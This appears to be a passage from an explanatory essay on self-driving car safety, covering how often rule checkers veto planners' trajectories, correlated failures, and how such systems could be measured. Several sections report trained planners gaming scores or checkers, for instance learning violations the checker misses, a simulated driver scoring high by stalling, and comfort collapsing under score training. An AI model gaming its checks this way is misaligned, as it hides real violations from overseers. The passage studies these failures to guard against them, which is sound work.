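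Each extra legal or moral condition is another possible reason to stop. Suppose a checker tests one condition ten times a second and wrongly rejects 1 trajectory in 100,000. If each mistake lasts three seconds, the checker causes a needless intervention about every 83 hours. With 200 conditions that all had that error rate and made separate mistakes, there would be a needless intervention about every 25 minutes. To get back to 83 hours, each condition could wrongly reject only 1 trajectory in 20 million. Moral conditions are particularly unlikely to be that precise, because people often disagree about which trajectories should be rejected.

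Checkers that fail in different situations catch more violations between them, but their false vetoes add up because they happen at different times. If all 200 conditions issued their false vetoes at the same moments, the car would still stop only once every 83 hours. Developers can limit false vetoes by reserving the veto for serious violations and letting the planner weigh the rest.

### Whether a planner learns to exploit the checker

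A planner's errors can start out independent of a checker's but become correlated with them during training. Suppose developers penalise the planner each time the checker vetoes a trajectory. The planner learns to avoid the violations that the checker catches, but it is not penalised for the ones the checker misses. Training might reduce the planner's violations from 1 in 100,000 decisions to 1 in a million, all of a kind that the checker misses. The veto log would then be empty, but the car would still commit a violation in 1 in a million decisions. If the checker's errors were independent and it missed one violation in ten, the rate would be 1 in 10 million.

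Experiments with driving scores suggest that this danger is real. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) compared four planners before and after training to raise a standard score, which does not measure how consistent each plan is with the one before it, an aspect of comfort. Training raised the score for all four. For three of them, a measure of this consistency fell steeply, from above 85 to 27.5 and 21.5 for two planners and from 63.7 to 19.7 for the third. A broader score that includes it fell by 3.8 to 6.1 points. The fourth planner lost only 1.9 points on the comfort measure, so the effect isn't inevitable.

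Planners can also score high on a badly designed metric in unintended ways. In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), an early version of a program for simulating drivers scored high on speed control by making most of the cars stall.

Developers can look for such gaps before training. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two in a score based on human ratings. The score tests a trajectory's position only three and five seconds ahead, so a car could swerve between those moments without losing points. It also compares the trajectory with up to three that people had rated and counts only the best result, so a planner could learn to copy whichever was easiest to match. For training, the researchers tested the position at every second from one to five and combined the ratings in a way that the planner could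 not influence. Measured by the original score, the planner still improved from 7.7 to 8.2 on scenes it had not trained on.

These are training scores, not vetoes, but a checker's verdicts would have much the same effect if developers trained on them. The University of Surrey group used the same encoded Highway Code rules for training and testing, so its high pass rates could not reveal a gap in those rules. It would be safer to train with one set of checks and use a differently built checker on the road. Even then, developers who retrain the planner after each veto gradually teach it what that checker misses, so they would need to keep some tests out of training.

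### The case for training constraints into the planner

Despite this danger, there are good reasons to teach the planner the rules. A planner that has learned to leave room for cyclists can propose a wider pass, whereas a checker can only reject the close one and trigger the fallback. Relying on vetoes can also hold the car back, as in Toyota's road test, where the checker made it lag behind human drivers more often. Training the planner can also reduce failures that the checker shares. In the opening example, halving all the planner's violations would halve the number that get through, while halving the checker's misses outside the shared part would remove only about 0.5%.

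Training works best when it rewards progress as well as safety. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025), a planner trained only on safety rewards avoided collisions well but made poor progress, and scored 72.0 overall. Adding a reward for progress raised the score to 82.4.

What a planner learns in one place may not carry over to another. Li and colleagues trained their planner on more than 51,000 rankings of good and bad actions from a single simulated town. Across eight towns, its average score was 32.5, the same as before the training. A written rule about red lights would apply in all eight if the car could detect the lights. Training is therefore better suited to reducing the number of vetoes than to replacing the checker. It also cannot correct how a planner behaves towards a cyclist the car has failed to detect.

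### Measurements that would settle the matter

Companies could answer most of these questions with data from their own cars. The most useful figures would be:

- how often the planner proposes a violation, for each rule and per 1,000 hours of driving
- the share of those violations that the checker misses, and the share of the misses that come from a shared cause
- how often the checker rejects an acceptable trajectory
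- what the car does after each veto, and how often that causes a crash, a near miss or a blocked road

The second figure is the hardest to collect, because a violation that both systems miss doesn't appear in the veto log, so someone else has to find it. Austin's school district did this when it recorded Waymo cars passing its buses. Companies could also pay people to review a random sample of drives, using video from cameras that the car doesn't use for driving.

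Developers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave their models pairs of contradictory statements, such as that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. If two models both label both statements true, both have made a mistake. A tester could ask two learned checkers whether a cyclist is more than 1.5 metres away, and then whether the cyclist is less than 1.5 metres away. This method would miss cases in which each checker's two answers are wrong but don't contradict each other.

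A driving version of Knight and Leveson's experiment would be more informative. Researchers would run a planner and several checkers on the same million simulated scenes, with the correct verdicts known in advance, and compare the number of joint failures with the number expected if they failed independently. They could also introduce faults, such as a frozen camera image or a misplaced lane line, to see which checkers still work. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) made this kind of comparison for programs written by twelve language models.

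In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at very high levels of reliability. To be 95% confident that joint failures happen less than once in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a joint failure. A thousand cars driving day and night would take more than 340 years to complete that many hours.

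Traffic violations are common enough to measure. To show that its cars break a particular rule less than once in 10,000 hours, a company would need about 30,000 hours of driving without a violation. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would cover that in three days, although checking the recordings would take much longer.
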